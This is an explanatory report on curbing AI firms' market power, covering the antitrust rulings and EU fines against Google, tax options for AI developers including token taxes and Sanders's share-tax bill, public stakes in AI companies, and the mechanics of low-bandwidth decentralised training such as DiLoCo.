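Chatbots like ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began, but they influenced the remedy. Mehta cited their rise as a reason for restraint, since investors were already funding serious challengers to Google. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products. Google can therefore pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but not to keep ChatGPT off the phone.

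It is less clear whether AI companies will get the search data. Google wants the appeals court to exclude them, arguing that they are already hugely successful without it, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The remedy took effect in February 2026, but as of late May Google had not been required to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified.

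In November the technical committee that oversees the sharing told the judge that AI companies could receive Google's results while Google blocked "grounding", as Koenig reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). Grounding means giving a model search results to base its answer on. Without grounding, an AI company could show users Google's links but couldn't use them to improve its chatbot's answers, which is what it most needs them for.

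Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, while the states want a ban on default payments. Without a ban, the states argue, Google can use its past profits to "buy tomorrow's defaults" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

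A second judge has declined to break up Google. Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. In September 2026 she refused to make it sell its advertising exchange and instead imposed rules of conduct with six years of oversight, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Since two proven monopolies didn't lead to a sale, a court is unlikely to separate a cloud company from its AI business soon.

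### The European fine and the American threat

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for two breaches of the Digital Markets Act. It fined Google €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services better positions in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

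The fine is roughly one day of revenue for Google's parent, Alphabet. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would exceed €30 billion. Keating reports in *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants* that the German MEP Alexandra Geese compared the company to a passenger whose fine for fare-dodging is less than the price of the ticket. Google objects that complying means removing features people like, such as instant prices for hotels and flights. The order to stop matters more than the money, and Google had already begun testing changes to its search results.

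The Commission has not yet settled how the decision applies to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which write answers to search queries. In a list of links, a regulator can check whether a rival's hotel service appears as prominently as Google's. Equal treatment is much harder to define when the software writes a single answer that mentions two hotels.

President Trump responded to the EU's fine on Google by threatening tariffs and a trade investigation, as Digital Journal's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports. He also demanded that the EU cancel its fines on American technology companies, according to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*. The EU had ratified a trade deal with the United States the month before, accepting 15% tariffs on most of its exports.

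European companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so each additional percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to

0.01 × €500 billion = €5 billion a year

That is more than five times the fine. Carmakers and winemakers would share the cost of a measure against Google, and they could press their governments to restrain the Commission. The threat had not visibly stopped the Commission by the end of November, when it was still preparing to designate the two American cloud services.

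### Opening Android and search data to AI rivals

A week before the fine, the Commission had applied the DMA directly to AI. It specified which Android features Google must open to competing assistants, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains. These include voice activation and permission to act in other apps, which an assistant needs to book a table or send a message. Google must also share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. Data sharing is due to start in January 2027 and the Android changes in July 2027.

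Google will still control access to some features. Between the draft and the final decision, the Commission put five of the remaining twelve behind a certification scheme that Google runs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). Some screening is reasonable, because an assistant that can operate other apps could also steal from them, but Google would decide which of its own competitors are safe.

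Google has challenged both decisions before the EU's General Court and reportedly asked it to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. To win a suspension, it must present a credible case, prove that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and persuade the court that its interests outweigh the public's. Macfarlanes considers Google's request stronger than the one that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost, because nobody can take back search data once competitors have it.

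### Court time and market time

| Case | Opened | First binding order | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US search case against Google | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| US advertising case against Google | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| DMA fine on Google | March 2024 | July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| EU interim order on WhatsApp | December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 months |
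| DMA orders on Android and search data | January 2026 | July 2026 | Under 6 months |

While the Commission was preparing its DMA fine, a different AI model took the lead every few weeks. Appeals add more years. The Commission fined Google in 2019 over advertising contracts from 2006 to 2016. In November 2026, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* described a case still before the EU's highest court.

In the two quickest procedures, the Commission didn't have to prove that a company had broken the law, which is the slowest step. For the Android and search data orders, it didn't have to show any breach by Google. For WhatsApp, it needed only an apparent abuse and a reason to act at once. But an authority that acts on an early view of a market is more likely to get it wrong.

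A slow case can still be worthwhile where the market moves slowly. Google still dominated search six years after the complaint, and data centres last for decades. Delay does the most damage when a new market is forming. If people get used to the assistant that came with their phone during the case, a later ruling will have to change their habits as well as the contracts.

### Does the market already limit these companies?

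Companies facing these cases argue that competition already limits their power. An Amazon spokesperson claimed in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'* that European cloud customers have more choice and lower prices than ever. There is good evidence that AI model customers also have more choice and lower prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $0.15 for the smaller GPT-4o mini in July 2024. No developer keeps the lead for long, and open-weight models are some months behind the leading models.

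New companies can also win users from the incumbents. ChatGPT began as a website, without default placement on any phone. Its search function now has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). This suggests that Google's defaults do not keep all competitors out.

But falling prices are weaker evidence of competition while investors are covering developers' losses, because developers may have to raise prices later. Competition among models has also not spread ownership of compute, which became more concentrated even as the leading model kept changing. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely for customers, but both pay the same few cloud companies whichever of them wins. SpaceX has shown that a newcomer can enter the cloud business, but few other companies could afford to.

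Competition authorities have little reason to break up model developers to lower prices. They have a better case against contracts that tie a developer to its investor's cloud, and against phone and software companies that shut out rival assistants.

More competition could also make AI less safe, since a developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut testing short. Developers can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. A lawsuit described by The Legal 500 accuses leading American developers of coordinating to slow AI progress. Companies that want to pause together for safety may need an exemption from lawmakers.

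## Taxes on AI firms and public ownership of their shares

Competition law can change how a dominant company treats its rivals, but the company keeps its profits and still decides what to build. A tax takes some of the profits but usually gives the government no say over the company's models. A tax paid in shares can give the government a say, since most shares come with votes.

| Instrument | What the government taxes | Who measures it | Who can avoid it | Effect on power |
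|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Yearly profit | The company, under audit | Companies that make losses or book profits in low-tax countries | Very little |
| Digital services tax | Revenue from users in the country | The company, under audit | Companies below the size thresholds | Very little |
| Tax on training compute | FLOP used to train a model | The developer or its cloud company | Developers that train abroad | Slows developers, newcomers included |
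| Token tax | Sales of model output | The cloud company | Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves | Moves some users away from the largest developers |
| Windfall-profit tax | Profit above a normal return | Tax officials, who must decide what is normal | Companies that book profits in low-tax countries | Makes dominance less rewarding |
| Tax paid in shares | Ownership of the company | The company's share register | Companies outside the government's reach | Can transfer votes |

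### Profits that move to another country

A corporate income tax takes a share of profit (21% at the federal level in the United States), so a developer that loses money owes nothing. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment in the year they buy them, so even a profitable company may owe little while it builds data centres.

Profitable companies can also move their profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that multinationals avoid tax by transferring intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A model's weights are well suited to this because a subsidiary in any country can own them, regardless of where the chips and customers are.

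Take a developer that sells $1,000 million of subscriptions in country A, which taxes profit at 25%, and spends $400 million there on staff and computing. It owes

0.25 × ($1,000m − $400m) = $150 million

Now let a subsidiary in country B, where the tax rate is 5%, own the weights and charge the business in A a licence fee of $500 million a year. The fee is a cost in A and income in B:

tax in A = 0.25 × ($1,000m − $400m − $500m) = $25 million

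tax in B = 0.05 × $500m = $25 million

The developer's total tax falls from $150 million to $50 million, although its customers, staff and model have not changed. Country A loses $125 million. Tax rules require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But leading developers rarely license their weights to unrelated companies, so Country A's tax inspectors have no market price to compare with the fee.

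Governments designed the global minimum tax to limit such savings. It sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on the profits that large multinationals make in each country. In the example, the company would owe another 10% on its profit in B, or $50 million, ignoring a deduction for local staff and equipment. Country B can collect this. If it doesn't, the original design lets the parent company's country collect it. If neither does, the other countries where the group operates can.

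In January 2026 the countries that negotiate these rules through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from those two fallbacks. Country B can still collect the top-up from such a group, but if it chooses not to, country A can't collect it instead. The United States relies on its own tax on its companies' foreign profits, at a rate of roughly 12.6 to 14%. Companies can reach that rate by averaging the tax they pay across high-tax and low-tax countries. Some of the missing $100 million may therefore go to B or the United States, but not to the country where the customers live.

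### Taxing revenue, and the American response

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue a company earns from a country's users, so a licence fee that lowers the company's profit does not reduce the tax. In the example, a 3% tax would bring country A $30 million, more than its 25% tax on the profit left after the fee. The drawback is that a company must pay even in years when it loses money.

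France has charged a 3% digital services tax since 2019, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes* (Jacobs, 2026). It applies to companies whose revenue from the taxed services exceeds €25 million in France and €750 million worldwide. The tax covers advertising and online marketplaces, so an AI company may owe it on revenue from advertisements in a chatbot, but probably not on subscriptions.

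Most companies that pay these taxes are American, and American governments of both parties have objected to the taxes. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, even if it has a trade deal with the United States. He may lack the legal power to do this quickly. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, and that the law he turned to next allows tariffs for only 150 days. Another law permits tariffs against unfair trade practices, but only after an investigation.

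Such pressure has nevertheless worked on some countries. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, while negotiating with Washington. France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria and Turkey kept their digital services taxes. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff On Countries Imposing Digital Services Tax* gives their rates as 2% to 5% and lists Belgium, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Poland as considering such a tax. French lawmakers proposed doubling their country's rate, and President Macron said France would not give in.

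Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than France, which also negotiates on trade as part of the EU. A small country that depends on the American market would find it hard to tax American AI companies if the US government objected.

### Taxing training

A government could tax the compute that goes into a model instead of the money that comes out. The EU and California already define their legal thresholds in training FLOP, so the unit exists. At 10 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a rate chosen only for illustration, a training run the size of Grok 4's would owe

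(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸) × $0.10 = $50 million

That is a thousandth of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026. A rate high enough to matter to the largest companies would burden a newcomer more, because it has to train its first model before it has any customers. A tax on final runs alone would miss the experiments that use most of the research compute, and to tax those too, officials would need records of nearly every job on a cluster. A developer could also train abroad and bring the finished weights home.

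Economists object to a compute tax mainly because of its effect on investment. In *The future of tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, add in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. They also argue that no special tax on AI can both sharply reduce the use of AI and raise a lot of money.

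A uniform tax slows the leading AI firm and its challengers together, so the leader stays ahead. People who want AI development to slow down may still see the slowdown as an advantage.

### Taxing answers by the token

Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax inference through a *token tax*, a surcharge on model output at the point of sale. If the rate is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the developer owes the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. It would also cover only final consumption, so a business that buys AI to make something else would pay nothing.

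The cloud company that runs the model would act as auditor. It already records how much compute its customers use and whether they are training or running models, and the law would require it to record tokens as well. It would then check the developer's figures in up to three stages:

- It compares the tokens that the developer reports with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
- If this doesn't settle the amount, it charges a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea from Norway's practice of taxing by such norms.
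- As a last resort, the developer must show outside auditors how the model produced its output, so that they can count the tokens themselves.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two stages reliably. A developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. It can also misreport the hidden tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. For now, the scheme depends on its last resort, which developers would oppose because it exposes trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues still rate the token tax "high" for auditability in their comparison of taxes, which seems generous.

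The auditors would not be independent either. Google would be auditing itself, and Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, would lose money if Anthropic paid more tax. A cloud company that also builds models would learn in detail how much its rivals' models are used.

#### When a developer changes its tokens

A token has no fixed length. A developer decides how its software divides text into tokens, and the same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another. Suppose a developer bills 1,000 million tokens at $10 per million, then switches to a method that needs only 800 million for the same text. If it raises the price to $12.50 per million, its customers still pay $10,000. A tax of $1 per million tokens would fall from $1,000 to $800, while a 10% tax on the bill would stay at $1,000.

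A percentage tax is therefore more robust. It also makes most of the auditing unnecessary, because inspectors can check invoices and bank payments, as they do for any sales tax. They would need token counts only if the government charged a fixed amount per token, perhaps to cover free chatbots, whose users receive no bill.

The same example weakens one of the arguments for taxing tokens instead of FLOP. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a developer halves the FLOP needed to write the code for a website, a FLOP tax halves too, although the model does the same work. A per-token tax also falls for the same work if each token covers more text. This doesn't worry them, because they expect the tax to encourage more efficient ways of dividing text into tokens. They also suggest separate standard rates for different languages.

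#### When the provider is abroad

A token tax is charged where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own could still collect it. Irwin and colleagues give Greece and Argentina as examples. But the cloud company with the records might have no staff or property in either country, and an Argentine court can't easily force it to hand over logs held in Virginia.

The EU already has a simpler method for taxing sales to consumers. It charges value-added tax on digital services according to where the customer lives, and makes foreign sellers register and pay. It could add a higher rate for AI without involving the cloud companies. The American government might still oppose the surcharge as another digital services tax. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its AI Act and its privacy law despite American opposition.

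#### When nobody sells the tokens

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to report one. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and propose research into an international register of advanced chips and into monitoring built into the hardware. A higher token tax would push more customers towards open-weight models. That would reduce the largest developers' market power, but also the tax revenue.

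The exemption for business use is a bigger problem. Governments generally tax wages more heavily than capital, which favours machines over workers, and Irwin and colleagues want to correct this. But an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax, because it would be using the AI as a business input, while a student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax. If the government taxed the insurer too, the insurer would pass the cost on in its premiums, and the companies it insures would pass it on in their prices. A token tax can't easily avoid this build-up of costs and also discourage companies from replacing workers.

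### Taxing consumption or profits instead

Korinek and Lockwood accept the exemption because they have a different aim, which is to replace tax revenue from labour if AI reduces the demand for workers. Labour provides about three quarters of American federal tax revenue. They recommend relying more on consumption taxes, which don't penalise investment. A tax on consumer chatbots would fit their plan, but taxes on robots, chips or computing power would not. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

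They would also tax *rents*, meaning returns above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. A windfall-profit tax tries to do this:

windfall tax = rate × (profit − normal return on the money invested)

If a company has invested $100 billion and a normal return is 10%, its first $10 billion of profit is exempt from a windfall tax. With a profit of $25 billion and a rate of 50%, it owes $7.5 billion and still has good reason to invest. Deciding what return is normal is hard. If only one frontier developer in five makes money, investors need a very large gain from that one to make up for the other four, and taxing this gain as a windfall would discourage the next investment. Gordon and Patel agree that a true windfall tax wouldn't discourage the use of AI, but warn that such profits are hard to capture and may be years away. Companies can also move these profits abroad through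 licence fees between subsidiaries.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax all capital income, whether or not it comes from AI. They rely on a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI could affect the federal debt. Official projections show the debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, and in the study's best case AI holds it to about 126%. Debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share of GDP. Gordon and Patel argue that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that lawmakers had solved a problem which only broader taxation can fix.

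The two pieces disagree about how much taxes on capital deter investment, but both are concerned with paying for government. Their proposals would leave developers' control over their models intact. The proposals could also make the state less willing to limit that control, because a government that depends on AI revenue has a reason to protect the companies that supply it, including from its own regulators.

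### Half of every AI company

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would tax AI companies by making them give the government half of their shares. The idea comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who wanted the public to be "owners with a voice" as well as recipients of money, according to the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. Companies could not avoid the tax by using licence fees to shift profits within the group, because a share in the parent company is a claim on all of the group's profits.

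Under the bill's text, a company is covered if its AI businesses together take in more than $200 million in a calendar year, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales and a small AI business would be exempt. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also counts only AI revenue, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes a tax on any AI company with "gross receipts" of at least $200 million, which sounds like its total sales.

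But the bill defines an AI business broadly, to include AI data centres, the chips and network equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the Treasury would adjust each year. Like OpenAI, Nvidia and server makers would have to hand over half their shares. The free-market American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading firms. The sales threshold of $200 million, which OpenAI earned in less than six days in 2025, is low enough to include much smaller firms.

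A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government. If it had 100 million shares, it would create another 100 million, and someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The government would receive half of each class of shares, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would usually still owe the tax.

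The company must also match every share it issues later, including shares for employees, with one for the government. To raise $1 billion from investors, it would have to issue $2 billion in shares and give half of them to the government for free. About $500 million of value would pass from the existing private shareholders to the government each time. Developers that need large sums would probably borrow more or build less.

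#### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would control the government's shareholder votes. The president would appoint its seven members from lists from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with the Senate's approval. At most four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

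With exactly half the votes, the Commission could block any decision that needs a majority of all shares, but could not pass one alone. Since some shareholders never vote, it would often have a majority of the votes cast. It would also appoint as many directors as its shares allow. Those directors would see the company's plans, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting the public to be able "to stand up and say no".

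The Commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and would be barred from using them to coordinate competing companies. It could press one developer to delay a dangerous model, but demanding the same delay from all of them might break the rule against coordination. The votes would also give the government power over what the models do, so someone would have to check the Commission.

#### Splitting off the AI business

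Before the tax applies, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make each covered company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The separated AI company could not own other kinds of business, lend to them or share directors with them. Google would have to split its models and AI data centres from the search business that uses them, a far bigger change than selling Chrome, which an American judge refused to order. Read literally, the bill would also bar pension funds from owning an AI company's shares, which its drafters almost certainly did not intend.

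Even after this break-up, a cloud company could apparently own both data centres and models, because the bill counts both as AI businesses. That would leave an important concentration of power in place, since the company could keep competing with the developers that rent its chips.

#### Whether the law would survive

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law's constitutionality. It doesn't name the grounds. The most obvious is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and courts have seldom treated a tax as a taking. But this tax would give the government half the company, whereas an ordinary tax is owed in money, which the owner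 can choose how to raise. Opponents could also argue that the transfer is a "direct" tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

A court may never have to decide, because the bill has little chance of passing the old Congress and Trump could veto a new version.

### A dividend and a vote

Sanders wants the public to receive dividends when AI companies do well, and he wants the public's representatives to have votes so they can influence what the companies do. These two goals can conflict.

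Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The bill authorises payouts of 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 for each American. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, since the fund would keep its shares. But private shareholders own the other half of each company and would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out

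2 × 0.05 × $7 trillion = $700 billion a year

That is close to the total that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, and that a government which sells shares to raise cash reduces its stake with each sale. If the Commission used its votes to force dividends, the companies would have less to invest and the stake might lose value.

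Avi-Yonah thinks the control is worth more than the revenue. He recommends a "golden share", which lets a government veto certain decisions regardless of its financial stake. The American government obtained one in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. Golden shares raise no money, so they avoid the dividend problem, and the veto can cover only a few matters, such as releasing a model's weights or moving data centres abroad.

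In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, with a dividend but no vote. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), governments and AI companies would together decide how to finance the fund, which would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI. Alaska has run a similar fund on oil money for decades. Its yearly payment fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. A fund like this can share out the profits of AI, but its small holdings in many companies would give it little influence over any one developer.

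The Trump administration has discussed a third arrangement, in which AI companies would hand over shares voluntarily. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered offering 5% of the company in July 2026 and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar amounts. No such deal had become public by early December.

The US government already owns shares in many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion since the start of Trump's second term, some made on untested legal authority. The best known is a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion and was worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026. It has been an excellent investment for taxpayers so far, but it came without board seats and gives the public no direct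 say in how Intel is run.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government can't be a neutral referee if it has a stake in one of the teams (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). This objection applies to dividends as much as to votes, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would bear half the cost of every fine the company paid, including fines the government itself imposed. Avi-Yonah also warns that voters may blame a government that owns an AI company for the harm the company's models do.

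Governments can sometimes influence a company without owning shares in it. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, reportedly under heavy pressure from the White House, although the government owned no stake in the company. About a week later, The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reported that Trump had privately raised the idea of acquiring one. It was unclear how he would do it, since the government had obtained its Intel shares by converting grants and Nvidia had received no comparable grants.

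## How a model is trained over slow connections, and what is lost

Decentralised training would spread the work over many owners' machines, whereas laws, taxes and public shareholding leave the computers where they are. The main technical obstacle is the amount of data these machines must exchange. A fast link between data centres can carry 400 gigabits per second, more than 6,000 times what a typical home connection can upload.

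### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary *data-parallel* training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. At every step, the groups divide a batch of text, and each uses its share to compute a *gradient*, a list of numbers indicating how each weight should change. The groups then exchange and average their gradients and apply the result, which keeps all the copies identical. No group can begin the next step until the exchange is complete.

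Epoch AI calculated how long these exchanges would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. If each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits, and each machine must send its own gradient and receive the average, one exchange takes

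2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

and the whole training run spends

235,000 × 8.3 days ≈ 5,300 years

on communication, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. On the same assumptions, a model can have at most about 600 million weights if each exchange is to finish within ten minutes.

### Exchanging every few hundred steps

The most influential remedy is to exchange less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method for training one model at several sites with slow links between them. A site can be a data centre or a single server, as long as the chips inside it have fast links. Each round has four steps:

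1. All M sites start from the same weights, θ. Each trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
2. Site *i* ends up with weights θᵢ and calculates how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
3. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
4. An *outer optimiser* uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

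The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.40 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, their average is 0.06, and the new shared weight is 0.44, the same as the average of the three sites' values. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

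v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past differences, μ sets how much of it carries over to the next round (0.9 is a common choice), and η sets the size of the update. Differences that keep pointing the same way build up, while those that keep changing direction largely cancel out.

In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A conventional run with the same compute and data, which exchanged gradients at every step, reached 15.30. A run that made eight times as many updates in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The sites started from a model that had already been through 24,000 steps of ordinary training, though starting from random weights made little difference.

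With H = 500, the DeepSeek-sized example needs only 470 exchanges:

470 × 8.3 days ≈ 3,900 days, or 10.7 years

If the sites also send 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, the time falls to an eighth:

3,900 days ÷ 8 ≈ 490 days, or 16 months

The calculation covers only the time for communication, not for the training itself. It also assumes that each machine can hold the model. The weights and the optimiser's records take up about 8 terabytes in ordinary training and about 13 in DiLoCo, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Nobody with a home connection has that much hardware. Finally, the calculation assumes no loss of quality, but Douillard and colleagues tested H = 500 only on models with up to 400 million weights, and the model in the example has about 1,700 times as many.

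Waiting longer between exchanges makes the model slightly worse. In the same 2023 experiments, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Larger models seem to be less affected by longer waits, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which tested intervals of up to 300 steps.

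### Sending fewer bits

A site can shrink its updates by rounding them. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used a 4-bit format in which one bit gives the sign and three give the size, so every number becomes plus or minus a power of two. They found no loss of quality, even in models with a billion weights.

Epoch AI says that using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduces the data exchanged by a factor of two to four. The correct factors are four and eight, since 32 ÷ 8 = 4 and 32 ÷ 4 = 8. Two to four would be right for a comparison with 16-bit numbers, which many training runs already use. The Streaming DiLoCo experiments probably used 16-bit numbers as their baseline too. Their ordinary run exchanged 441 terabytes and the new method 1.1, or 400 times less. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step accounts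 for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of four is consistent with rounding from 16 bits to 4.

A site can also send only the largest changes, which is known as *sparsification*. On its own, this does more harm than rounding. When Douillard and colleagues set some values to zero in a model with 500 million weights, quality fell noticeably, and it fell most when they chose the values at random.

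*Error feedback* is meant to repair the damage by saving what a site leaves out and adding it to later updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. In each round a site calculates

u = βe + Δ

sent = round(largest values of u)

new e = u − sent

where e is the store of unsent changes and β, here 0.95, is the fraction of it that survives each round. Suppose a weight changes by 0.01 every round, and only changes above 0.03 are large enough to send. The stored value grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, then to 0.0285, and in the fourth round it reaches 0.037 and goes out. A small but persistent change therefore gets through, although late and slightly reduced (the four changes add up to 0.04).

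The Covenant run kept 64 of every 4,096 values. Each needed 2 bits for its size and sign and 12 for its position, so the compression was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

DiLoCo's saving comes on top of this, because the sites exchanged updates only every 30 steps.

### Sending while training continues

In plain DiLoCo, the sites stop work during each exchange and send the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and sends them at different times. For a model with 24 layers, this cuts the peak amount of data sent at once by a factor of eight, though the total stays the same.

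The sites also continue training while a fragment is on its way. When the shared version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own:

θ ← α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version

With α = 0.5, the two count equally. A delay of up to ten steps raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues still recommend no more than five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

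The Streaming DiLoCo paper also simulated the connection speed needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time. For a model with 100 billion weights, ordinary training needed about 300 gigabits per second, while Streaming DiLoCo with all its improvements needed between 1 and 5. Even 1 gigabit per second is about 17 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example, so the method suits data centres and well-connected offices better than homes.

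The parts of the method may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to use the overlap without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. We therefore can't assume that the savings from separate techniques multiply, though this result doesn't count against the complete method.

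### Splitting the model itself

All these methods require every site to hold the whole model. The alternative is to give each machine only a few layers, so a home computer with one graphics card can take part, however large the model is. The first machine processes some text and passes its results, the *activations*, to the next, and so on down the chain. The corrections then travel back up the chain.

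A model's *width* is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token. Doubling the width doubles the data that machines exchange but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of training time in a wider model. SWARM, a training method from 2023, relies on this effect and reroutes work when a machine fails or falls behind.

The amounts are still large. Suppose the width is 8,192, as in the Covenant model, and each number takes 16 bits. A machine in the middle of the chain uploads one set of numbers forwards and another backwards for every token. At 60 Mbps it can handle

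60 million ÷ (2 × 8,192 × 16) ≈ 230 tokens per second

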